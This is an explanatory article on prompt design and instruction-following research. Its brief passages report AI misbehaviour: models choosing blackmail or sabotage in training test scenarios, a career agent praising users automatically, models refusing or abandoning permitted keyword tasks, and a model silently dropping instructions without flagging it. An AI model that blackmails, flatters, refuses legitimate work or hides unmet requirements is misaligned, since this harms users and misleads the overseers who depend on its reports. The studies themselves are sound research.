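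Anthropic knew that the rule would sometimes be wrong, but accepted this because older models wrote many incorrect comments without it. The company says the rule can be wrong when users have their own preferences about documentation, or when very complex code needs a comment of several lines. For example, a function that calculates interest under three calendar conventions is hard to maintain if nobody explains which convention applies where, and that explanation won't fit on one short line.

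The rule also conflicted with other instructions. In transcripts of its own staff's work, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user and separate instruction files each added instructions. Claude could usually infer what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning.

Under the new rule, Claude should write code that reads like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". In a file with hardly any comments, the result is much the same as under the old rule. In a library where every function has a full description, Claude should now write full descriptions too. The rule's author no longer has to know what kind of project the user has, because the model can read the existing code.

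The new wording also has gaps. A new project has no surrounding code to match. And if the complicated interest function is in a file with few comments, the wording, taken literally, still discourages explaining it, so the model has to use judgement. Anthropic says newer models can do this. The company made the change as part of a much larger cut to the prompt and measured no loss on its coding evaluations afterwards, but it has published no figures for the comment rule alone. Tests of whether a program works could easily miss a change in the quality of its comments.

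### Where absolute words belong

The comment rule conflicted with general advice in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*. The guide reserves words such as ALWAYS, NEVER, "must" and "only" for things that should hold in every case, such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For judgement calls, such as when to search, use a tool or ask the user a question, it recommends decision rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reported this advice in April 2026.

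The guide's rule about searching shows how much a full decision rule contains. The model starts with one broad search and answers if the top results support the core of the request. It searches again only in one of five situations:

- the results don't answer the core question;
- a required fact, date, owner or source is missing;
- the user asked for a comparison or complete coverage;
- the model has to read a particular document or record;
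- the answer would otherwise include an important claim without support.

A final sentence rules out further searches just to improve phrasing or add examples. The word "only" appears here despite the general warning, but it introduces a list of conditions. The model still has to decide what is "required" and "important". A strict ban on second searches would prevent it from making those decisions and produce wrong answers whenever the first search failed, while "search thoroughly" would give it no reason to stop.

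OpenAI says this is because earlier models needed step-by-step direction to stay on track, while with GPT-5.5 the same text can add noise or make answers mechanical. It gives no test results for this. Its later guide, *Using GPT-6*, doesn't repeat the warning about absolute words. The guide describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but more sensitive to unclear or conflicting ones, which can make it stop work early. Its sample prompts mix decision rules, such as repeating tests only when a failure or a new change justifies it, with flat bans on words like "delve". If newer models do follow instructions more closely, a mistaken absolute rule probably does more harm than it used to, because the model is less likely to ignore it.

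Whether a rule should be an invariant depends partly on how serious an error would be. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives three conditions that favour firm rules: errors would have severe consequences, the model's own judgement may not be reliable enough, or people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The old comment rule met the second condition when Anthropic wrote it, but stopped meeting it when the models improved. In the refund assistant, "do not promise an amount that the account does not show" should stay absolute. It meets the third condition whichever model is used, because some customers will argue for money they aren't owed. "Pass the case to a staff member" should apply only in specified cases, because an assistant that always did so would be useless.

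### General principles in training

Part of the case for general rules comes from training experiments. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) had one model compare pairs of replies against written principles, then used its choices to train a second model to score replies. Some principles targeted five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. Under others, the model only had to choose the reply that was better for humanity. The general principles worked nearly as well on most traits, but only in the largest of five model sizes, at 175 billion parameters. On one trait, a model's insistence that it has its own identity, the scoring model preferred the safer reply just under 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The specific principles still gave finer control.

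A general principle also leaves some of its content unstated. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, whose biases are hard to detect before the model is in use.

Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to strict rules in most cases, partly because they consider Claude capable enough to be trusted as a company trusts an experienced professional. They also think that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. For example, a model might be trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. It might then conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations.

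*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that reasons help. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations resembling tests that tempt a model into blackmail or sabotage. Training on examples of good conduct alone reduced misconduct on the tests from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also explained the model's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

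None of this automatically applies to prompts. Kundu and colleagues applied their general principles to 97,706 pairs of replies, and the results changed a model's weights. A prompt policy gives the model a sentence once per request, surrounded by other text. The model then has to write a reply that satisfies it, which is harder than picking the better of two finished replies. The worry that a model will learn the wrong lesson also depends on training, where a habit learned in one setting can spread to others. A clumsy line in the refund assistant's prompt can spoil the shop's conversations, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

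The experiment on reasons is also easy to misapply to prompts, because it tested explanations in the replies the model learned from. To get the better examples, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt while the model was writing its replies, then deleted those instructions before training on the results. A prompt author who adds a reason to each rule is doing something different. The reason may well help the model handle a case the rule's author didn't foresee, but that needs its own test. Only the argument from capability applies directly to prompts, and only as far as the particular model is capable.

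### A career agent checked against its own prompt

Evidence from deployed prompts is rarer, because someone has to compare thousands of replies with the instructions behind them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) makes this comparison for a GPT-4o agent that talked to young adults about their careers in 2025. The conversations were part of a randomised trial that compared them with written journaling. The trial had two rounds, the first with students and the second with a national online sample, and the trial team rewrote the system prompt between rounds. Two people coded a sample of the transcripts for moves such as praise, advice and challenge. Language models, tested against those human labels, then coded all 17,930 turns.

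| Behaviour | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies of at most two sentences | Avoid long responses | 24% of turns | Keep replies to 1–2 sentences | 72% of turns |
| Advice | Offer suggestions or insights | 20% | Not mentioned | 8% |
| Validation (praise, approval or reassurance) | Only when necessary or appropriate | 84% | Don't validate automatically | 52% |
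| Challenge | Not mentioned | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |
| Several questions in one turn | Ask one question at a time | 39% | No such rule | 42% |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed rules whose results can be counted, but not rules about manner. For example, the number of short replies tripled when a numerical sentence cap replaced a vague request, although the share of replies within the cap fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. The instruction to challenge people gently had no visible effect, and more than half of the participants in the second round went through all four sessions without being challenged.

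The comparison can't establish that the wording caused the differences, because the participants changed along with the prompt. Students and a national sample may write differently and draw different replies. This problem affects the result for challenge less than the others, since the rate stayed near 1% in both groups. But the coders counted a challenge only when the agent raised a doubt that the participant hadn't already voiced, so questions that pressed participants on their own worries didn't count. The instruction to challenge participants also appeared in the same sentence as instructions to ask open-ended and clarifying questions, and the prompt called for a warm and supportive tone. The agent asked open questions in 79% of its turns, so it was following most of that sentence.

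The results also don't divide as neatly between countable rules and rules about manner as the paper's conclusion suggests. "Ask one question at a time" is easy to count, but the agent broke it in about two turns out of five. The first prompt required at least fifteen responses from the participant in each session, and only 7% of sessions got that far. Validation, which the paper treats as a matter of manner, fell by 32 points under the firmer wording. Detecting advice, which the paper treats as countable, required the same trained coders as detecting praise. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that GPT-4o had a strong habit of praising people and rarely contradicting them, and that a short phrase in a prompt was too weak to overcome it. About 40% of the praise consisted of brief openers such as "Great", but even without those the agent praised people in roughly a third of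 its turns. It did so automatically, at about the same rate whether they were exploring options, describing a setback or typing a few words.

Despite these doubts, the practical advice to replace vague rules with countable ones still holds. Nepal and colleagues would replace "Do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one approving phrase per reply, and none in a reply that asks the participant to choose. Because no wording may be enough to make a model challenge participants, they suggest that a second model write one counterpoint per session and that the team count how many reach the participant. They didn't test these rewrites and don't promise that models will follow them more often. They argue that somebody will notice when a countable rule fails, whereas nobody noticed that the rule about challenge failed almost every time.

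An agent can also follow an instruction too rigidly. The script required it to have each participant settle on a goal, an obstacle or a next step. Participants wouldn't choose after 15% of the requests they answered, and the agent almost always asked again. The choices they then made were the least firmly worded in the data. People who received more of these requests finished the trial with more doubts about their career plans, and this was the only one of 32 such associations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Undecided people naturally get more requests, so the requests may not have caused the doubt. Still, the script made no exception for people who weren't ready to choose. A decision rule could add one by having the agent ask once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer.

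### What a short prompt leaves out

General rules allow short prompts, which leave the model to infer whatever the author didn't state. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They drew up 20 requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from real prompts, brainstorming by GPT-4o and an analysis of errors, and at least one of three human annotators supported each one. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotating combinations, so that the team could compare replies when a requirement was stated and when it wasn't. Programs and language models checked the replies.

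Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which replies met it by 22.6% on average, but the effect varied widely. Across Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, replies met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The share was highest for o3-mini, a reasoning model, at 44.7%. Across the three models, it was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. A travel assistant won't reliably warn about the weather, or mention visas to someone going abroad, unless the prompt includes that instruction.

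This is a good argument for writing decision rules, since a decision rule is a conditional requirement written down. Developers seem to use many of their words on requirements that models would often meet anyway, as the models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told. The author of a prompt has to state a preference such as including a weather warning, because a reply without one may be perfectly good for another company's product. For the same reason, a failed guess isn't always a mistake by the model.

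A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after an update. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. When the version changed, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable answers. A developer who had never asked for skimmable answers, because the May version always wrote them, would have had no instruction in the prompt to check, and perhaps no test.

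Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim can break other rules about its format. Compliance also fell for requirements with no obvious conflict, such as "use analogies and examples", where GPT-4o's compliance fell by 81.3%. These models are now old, and how compliance changes with the number of rules is a separate question.

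Yang and colleagues propose choosing which requirements to state. Their program tried different subsets on Llama 3.3 70B and scored each on all 20 requirements, including those it had left out. It shortened prompts that began with 19 requirements by more than 40% and raised the average score by 3.8 points. About three-quarters of that gain came from product descriptions, where the score rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. Travel advice improved by less than a point and code explanation by about two. The program dropped 77% of the format requirements, which fits the finding that models meet most of those by default. A second program kept more of the requirements but reworded, merged and reordered them, and raised the average score by 5.8 points, so clearer wording can help at least as much as cutting.

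The refund assistant's prompt can probably omit "be polite" and "answer in complete sentences". The rule that sends a disputed record to a staff member has to stay, because it applies to few conversations and no model could guess the shop's procedure. When the shop removes an instruction, it should keep the test for it, so that it finds out if the next model is no longer polite without being told to be.

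## How compliance falls as rules are added

Two rates describe how well a model follows a list of rules. The per-rule rate is the average share of rules that a response satisfies, and the all-rules rate is the share of responses that satisfy every rule. If the refund assistant has ten rules and breaks exactly one in every response, its per-rule rate is 90% and its all-rules rate is zero.

### How small failure rates compound

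Suppose a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. The probabilities then multiply:

> all-rules rate = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Per-rule rate | All of 5 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |

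A model that follows each of 100 rules 99% of the time would follow all of them in just over a third of its replies.

The share of replies that follow every rule depends on whether failures cluster in a few replies or spread over many. If a model follows each of 20 rules in 99% of replies, that share is 99% when all the failures fall in the same replies and 80% when no reply contains more than one. With 100 rules, it can be anywhere from zero to 99%, so it has to be measured directly.

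In an early test, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave ten models up to ten instructions about the form of a text, or up to six about the style of a program. Kutomanov (2026) quotes their figures for GPT-4o in *Instruction Capacity*, a critique of such tests. As the number of instructions rose from one to ten, the model's per-rule rate fell from 94% to 85% and its all-rules rate fell from 94% to 21%, close to the 20% that the simple formula gives (0.85¹⁰). Harada and colleagues could predict a model's performance to within about 10% from the number of instructions alone.

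The same experiment shows that these failures are easy to miss. When prompts contained ten instructions, a program that checked every instruction passed 21% of the responses, but a language model acting as judge passed 66%. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out that a model raises no error when it drops an instruction.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

The best-known test with long lists of instructions is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues published in July 2025 in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* A model has to write a professional business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, such as "accountability" or "strategy". Each word is one instruction, and a program searches the report for it. The team ran 20 models from seven providers, five times at each list length.

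| Model | 10 keywords | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

These are per-rule rates, and 68.9% was the best result at 500 keywords. Compliance declined in three ways. The two strongest reasoning models stayed near-perfect up to some threshold and then fell quickly, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and the weakest models lost most of their compliance by 100 keywords and then levelled off. As the lists grew, models mostly left words out instead of writing a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

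The program retried the request whenever a model refused, returned a bare list of words or wrote an incoherent report. The scores leave out those failures, so they somewhat overstate how well the models did. Some of the scored reports were still strained. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

In May 2026, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring and evaluating AI agents, reported a rerun of the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It repeated the original test on three of the 2025 models and got similar curves, with differences of up to about ten points at 500 keywords. Newer models scored 100% at 500, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words before they began to fail. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Arize puts the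 typical ceiling for the new models at about 2,000 keywords, compared with 200 to 300 a year earlier.

Each new model failed in its own way:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved most like the older models. It began to leave words out at about 750 keywords and missed nearly half at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused to answer at all. Arize blames a safety filter that reacts to combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which become more likely as the list grows. After Arize had removed suspicious words and retried many times, Opus still included only about half of 5,000.
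- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000. Beyond that it often spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- GPT-5.5 sometimes started a report, stopped partway and explained politely that the request was impractical. The message that Arize prints refers to 4,000 terms, so a refusal of this kind may account for the dip.

The improvement is too large to be noise, but the ceilings are rough estimates. Arize made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek in the entire project, including trial runs, so each point on the curves is based on a handful of reports. Arize concludes that developers can now write very long instruction files. It also warns that its test measures whether models include named items and doesn't prove that they follow every other kind of instruction.

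### Twelve constraints that are hard to keep

Other kinds of instruction give much worse results. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models in August 2026 on prompts with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types. Given four constraints, a model might have to write an essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using no word longer than eight letters, and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other types required an exact number of characters, sentences of steadily increasing length, or the solution to a logic puzzle in a set format. One program rejected combinations that no text could satisfy, and others scored each constraint as a pass or a failure, making 369,753 checks in total.

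Averaged over all the models, the per-rule rate with k constraints followed a simple formula:

> per-rule rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

On average, models follow a single constraint 72% of the time, and each added constraint cuts the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points. However, results differ greatly between models.

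| Model | Per-rule rate, 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | All-rules rate falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

For 12 of the 15 models, the all-rules rate was below 50% with three constraints or fewer.

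Some of these low scores come from the test's limit on output. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including reasoning, and some ran out before finishing or mixed their reasoning into the answer. Opus 4.7 had a limit of 16,384 tokens and ranked second, but it would have ranked tenth under the smaller limit. The figures for DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most doubtful, because those models often failed to mark where their answer began and ended, and the program then scored everything they had written.

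### Why the averages do not multiply out

With eight constraints, responses satisfied each one 41% of the time on average, and 5.7% of responses satisfied all eight. The compounding formula gives less than 0.1% (0.41⁸).

Most of the error in the prediction comes from averaging the models' unequal per-rule rates before multiplying. At eight constraints, the per-rule compliance rate was 80.2% for GPT-5.5 and 12.1% for DeepSeek. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging the 15 results increases the prediction to about 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

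Some constraints are also harder to follow than others. Models avoided a forbidden word in 90% of cases, but avoided repeating any word in only 28%. These differences raise the rate of following every rule only when easy constraints end up in the same prompt. The filter against impossible combinations may have grouped easy constraints together, since it rejected about 82% of the sets of eight and the remaining sets were not a random sample.

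The remaining gap probably comes from failures that occur together. A response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on the sentence count, and a refusal breaks nearly every constraint. Failures also occur together within a single model. Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of the constraints in prompts that had five. If its failures were independent, it would have met all five in 33% of those prompts, but it did so in at least half.

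Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between two constraints was only 0.067. But eight constraints form 28 pairs, and small correlations across that many pairs can together have a large effect on joint success. Vasileva's own comparison with independence is also hard to interpret. Predicted and actual success differ by 26 points even for prompts with one constraint, where there is nothing to combine, apparently because the prediction used pass rates pooled over prompts of every length. The compounding formula is useful as a warning, but it can greatly underestimate how often a particular model satisfies every constraint.

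### Eighty rules and almost no perfect essays

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested lists closer in length to a real policy. In July 2026, five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were the same in every list: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The next table gives the all-rules rate, based on 160 essays per model at each list length.

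| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Four of the 800 essays written with 80 rules were perfect, and none were with 120 or 160. Eliav's summary that perfect essays disappear by 80 rules is therefore not strictly accurate.

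Eliav also varied the presentation. The rules appeared as a formatted list, plain text, continuous prose or a table, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. No format or placement prevented the collapse. No format was consistently best, and most differences were small, but with 40 rules written as prose, Gemini 3.5 Flash's per-rule rate was 18 points lower than with plain text, often because it returned a fragment of its own checking instead of an essay. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message improved Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points, reduced Gemini's by 8.7, and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5's. Prompt authors have to test the placement of rules case by case, as they do with worked examples.

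Compliance with each individual rule fell less than the table might suggest. If Sonnet 5's failures were independent, its 93.8% with ten rules would correspond to a per-rule rate of 99.4%, and its 23.8% with forty rules to 96.5%. If the per-rule rate had stayed at 99.4%, 77% of its essays with forty rules would have followed every rule. Compounding therefore accounts for the fall from 93.8% to 77%, and the three-point drop in the per-rule rate accounts for the rest.

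### Reconciling the results

GPT-5.5 appears in two of these studies. In one it included 99% of 5,000 keywords, but in the other it met only 53% of the constraints when there were twelve. The results differ mainly because a keyword only has to appear once, and nothing written later can undo that, whereas a ban on repeated words can be broken at any point up to the last word. Vasileva's results fit this explanation. With each added constraint, constraints on structure, such as the number of sentences or characters, lost twice as large a share of their original success rate as constraints on letters and words.

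The compliance rate also depends on whether it is measured per rule or per report. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords lacks about 50 of them. If a client needed every keyword, GPT-5.5 would fail almost every time. To have a 50% chance of producing a complete report, it would need to follow each rule about 99.986% of the time. The next table puts some of the results on the same scale.

| Model and test | Per-rule rate | Rules broken per response | All-rules rate |
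|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 instructions about form | 85% | 1.5 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 500 keywords | 68.9% | 156 | practically zero |
| GPT-5.5, 5,000 keywords | 99% | 50 | practically zero |
| GPT-5.5, 6 of Vasileva's constraints | 85.8% | 0.9 | at least 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 40 of Eliav's rules | about 96.5%, if independent | 1.4 | 23.8% |

The two entries of "practically zero" are estimates, because neither keyword test published an all-rules rate.

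Kutomanov raises a more basic objection to such comparisons. When all the rules govern one text, each new rule narrows the set of acceptable texts and so makes the task harder. In the code experiment by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. The results don't separate the effect of losing track of a rule from the difficulty of satisfying all six in one program. The same applies to Eliav's short essays, which had to fit more and more required words into a limited length.

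To separate the two causes, Kutomanov built a test in which rules can't interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless sequence of words and a list of word replacements to make. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 replacement rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number of rules fell to 18 or 19. On IFScale's keyword test, the same model scored 94% with ten keywords and 66% with fifty. The tasks are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but part of the decline in the keyword test probably comes from having to fit the words into a sensible report.

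*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports another threshold, at 15 constraints, above which compliance drops distinctly in nearly all the models it tested. The thresholds of 7, 15, 80 and 2,000 measure different things, and none of them is a general limit on prompt length.

### Planning, checking and trying again

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing. It brought no consistent gain over a control group that had the same output allowance but no instruction to plan. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, did slightly worse with planning, as its rate of following every rule fell below 50% one constraint sooner. The larger output allowance helped even without planning, raising DeepSeek's threshold from three constraints to five.

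Self-correction, in which the model checks and revises its own response, raised the all-rules rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but had no effect for Opus 4.7. DeepSeek, the weakest of the three, gained most, presumably because more of its mistakes were easy to repair.

Retries helped more, though much less than arithmetic would suggest. Vasileva had each model write five responses and counted a success if any one of them satisfied every constraint. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

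> 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If each response has a 30% chance of passing and failures are independent, at least one of five responses will pass 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, where independent failures would have given 51 to 54. The five responses almost always differed in wording, but a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. Retries also require a way to recognise a good response. A program did this in the benchmark, but the refund assistant has no program that can tell whether a reply misread the shop's policy.

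Repeating the rules is a simpler remedy. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models followed formatting instructions 2–21% less often when they also had another task to do. Emphasising the instructions and repeating them at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%. When several instructions were combined, however, one model followed all of them less than half the time, and the reminder became unreliable. That part of the experiment used only ten prompts per condition and one run, so it is weak evidence of how many rules a reminder can support.

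The order of the rules seems to matter only in long lists. In IFScale, models made more errors on the last third of the list than on the first third. This bias peaked at 150 to 200 keywords, then faded as models became overwhelmed. Vasileva shuffled up to twelve constraints and found practically no effect. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* found that Claude and Gemini models did better on later constraints, unlike Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Putting the most important rule first is harmless, but these results give little reason to expect much benefit.

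Adding rules can also make a model worse at its main task. Kutomanov notes that in the experiments on forgotten instructions, a requirement about form cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. In IFScale, most models kept their reports coherent as the number of keywords grew, but o3 and o4-mini did not. A team that counts only broken rules could therefore miss a decline in answer quality.

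### How far a policy resembles these tests

In the keyword, constraint and essay tests, every rule applies to every response, but most rules in a policy don't apply most of the time. The refund assistant's rule on gift cards doesn't apply to a customer who paid in cash, and its rule on Christmas returns matters for only a few weeks a year. Suppose the policy has 100 rules and a typical reply involves five. If the model follows each rule 99% of the time, it follows all five in 95% of replies, compared with 37% if all 100 applied.

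The dormant rules can still cause errors, because a model may apply one where it doesn't belong. If each of the other 95 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misapplied in a given reply, 91% of replies have no such errors, and the share of fully correct replies falls from 95% to 86%. These failure rates are invented for illustration, and the shop would have to run its own tests to find the true ones.

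The closest experiment to this situation comes from programming. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that every new or changed function must begin with a particular comment. The rule was in the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session, along with varying amounts of the material found in real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines, 65% at 100 lines, 68% at 250 and 64% at 500. The differences were not statistically significant, and a further analysis found evidence that length had no effect, although the experiment could have missed a modest one.

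McMillan's result supports the idea that adding unrelated text does little to reduce compliance with a simple rule. But the agent ignored an easy instruction in about a third of cases even when the file was short. The task affected compliance more than the file did, with 84% compliance when the agent built a button and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell during a session. On one task, the agent marked 98% of component functions among the first three it wrote, but only 14% of those it wrote after the fifteenth. McMillan noticed this pattern after collecting the data, and it was much weaker on another task, so the finding needs to be replicated.

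The more times a rule applies in one job, the less likely a model is to follow it every time, just as with a longer list of rules. If an agent marks each function it writes 95% of the time, it will mark all fifteen functions in only 46% of sessions. Long conversations create a similar risk for a chat assistant. Kutomanov describes a benchmark called SEQUOR in which compliance fell over 50 turns by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. The model that scored those conversations wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers, so scoring errors could explain the first drop, but the second is too large to dismiss for that reason.

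Compliance is also low in tests built from real prompts. AgentIF, another benchmark that Kutomanov discusses, uses instructions from actual agent applications, which contain 11.9 constraints on average, some of them conditional. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. A language model had to judge some of the constraints, so this figure is less certain than a count of keywords.

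For the refund assistant, the number of rules is therefore a poor guide to risk. The shop should count the rules that apply to every reply, such as those on length, tone and the sources of an answer, because the assistant must follow them all in the same few sentences, and each one adds to the chance of a breach. It can then test the conditional rules on conversations where they apply and on some where they nearly do. The all-rules rate also counts every breach equally, whether the reply ran one sentence too long or promised £40 that the shop didn't owe. The shop would learn more from a separate rate for the few rules that protect money than from a single score for the whole policy.

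## What happens when every failure gets its own rule

The refund assistant wrongly tells a customer that the shop won't take back a coat bought in the sale. The shop's documents treat sale goods like any others. A member of staff adds the line "Do NOT say that sale items are non-refundable", asks about the coat again and gets the right answer. A week later, another customer wants to return opened earrings from the same sale. The shop never takes back opened earrings, for hygiene reasons, but the new line discourages the assistant from saying so, and the assistant may approve the refund. Nobody tested that question after adding the line, because the assistant had always answered it correctly.

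Programmers call a small correction like this a patch. When a patch breaks something that used to work, they call the new fault a regression.

### What a patch can cost

A patch that fixes most cases of a failure can still make an assistant worse overall. Suppose that 1% of requests fail in the same way and the other 99% go well. A patch that fixes 80% of the failures raises the success rate by 0.8 percentage points. If it also spoils 1% of the other requests, it lowers the rate by 0.99 points, so the assistant gets slightly more wrong than before.

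Staff would probably not notice damage on this scale. If they tried 20 other random requests, they would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of finding at least one spoiled answer. The chance would be 63% with 100 requests and 95% with 300. They should find the damage sooner if they pick requests that resemble the patched one, such as other questions about sale goods.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, tested a program that repairs "skills", files of written instructions that an agent reads before a particular kind of task. A model proposes an edit, and the program reruns a selection of tests to see what the edit fixed and broke. Across 201 edits, 40.6% of the failures that had prompted them went away, and 93.1% of the tests that had passed before still passed. If an edit fixes 40.6% of the failures among related requests and breaks 6.9% of the successes, it does more harm than good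 when more than about 85% of those requests already work.

The true rate of damage could be lower, because the program mostly reran tests related to the edited line, where damage is most likely, and because a model's answers vary a little between runs even without edits. It could also be higher, because the records include only repair runs that ended with a better score.

One of the skills, for answering questions about scanned documents, told an agent to return only the requested value and to leave out units unless the question asked for them. A company's accounts gave its turnover as "41,809.82 crores", and the agent answered "41,809.82", which is too small by a factor of ten million. An edit told the agent to keep a unit when the document prints it as part of the value. This corrected the turnover, but in another test the agent added a comma to an amount written out in words, and the strict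 scoring marked it wrong. A different edit, which taught an agent to give a page number as "2" instead of "2 OF 2", corrected three wrong answers but made six correct ones wrong.

When the program traced failures to places in the file that needed repair, 292 of the 315 places were existing instructions and only 23 were gaps where a new one could go. These counts rely on the agent's own reports of which instructions it had used, which Li and colleagues didn't check. Still, the turnover case shows the risk of adding a rule for each failure. The existing rule about units was too broad, and a new rule about crores would have left it in place to cause the same mistake with tonnes.

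### Rules that cannot all hold

A long list of patches can also contain rules that contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj studied such conflicts in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*. They wrote 24 instructions about form and content, such as "use the word 'therefore'" or "at most 50 words", and used the 22 that a program could check. They gave three models requests for advice along with random stacks of up to 20 of these instructions. The table shows the per-rule rate.

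| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

Given eight rules at once, GPT-5-mini followed four of them in one reply. It answered in JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data, kept to 50 words, used "therefore" and mentioned a year. Without flagging this, it broke the other four, which called for a closing line beginning "Summary:", a title of at most ten words, a heading for assumptions, and lower-case letters throughout.

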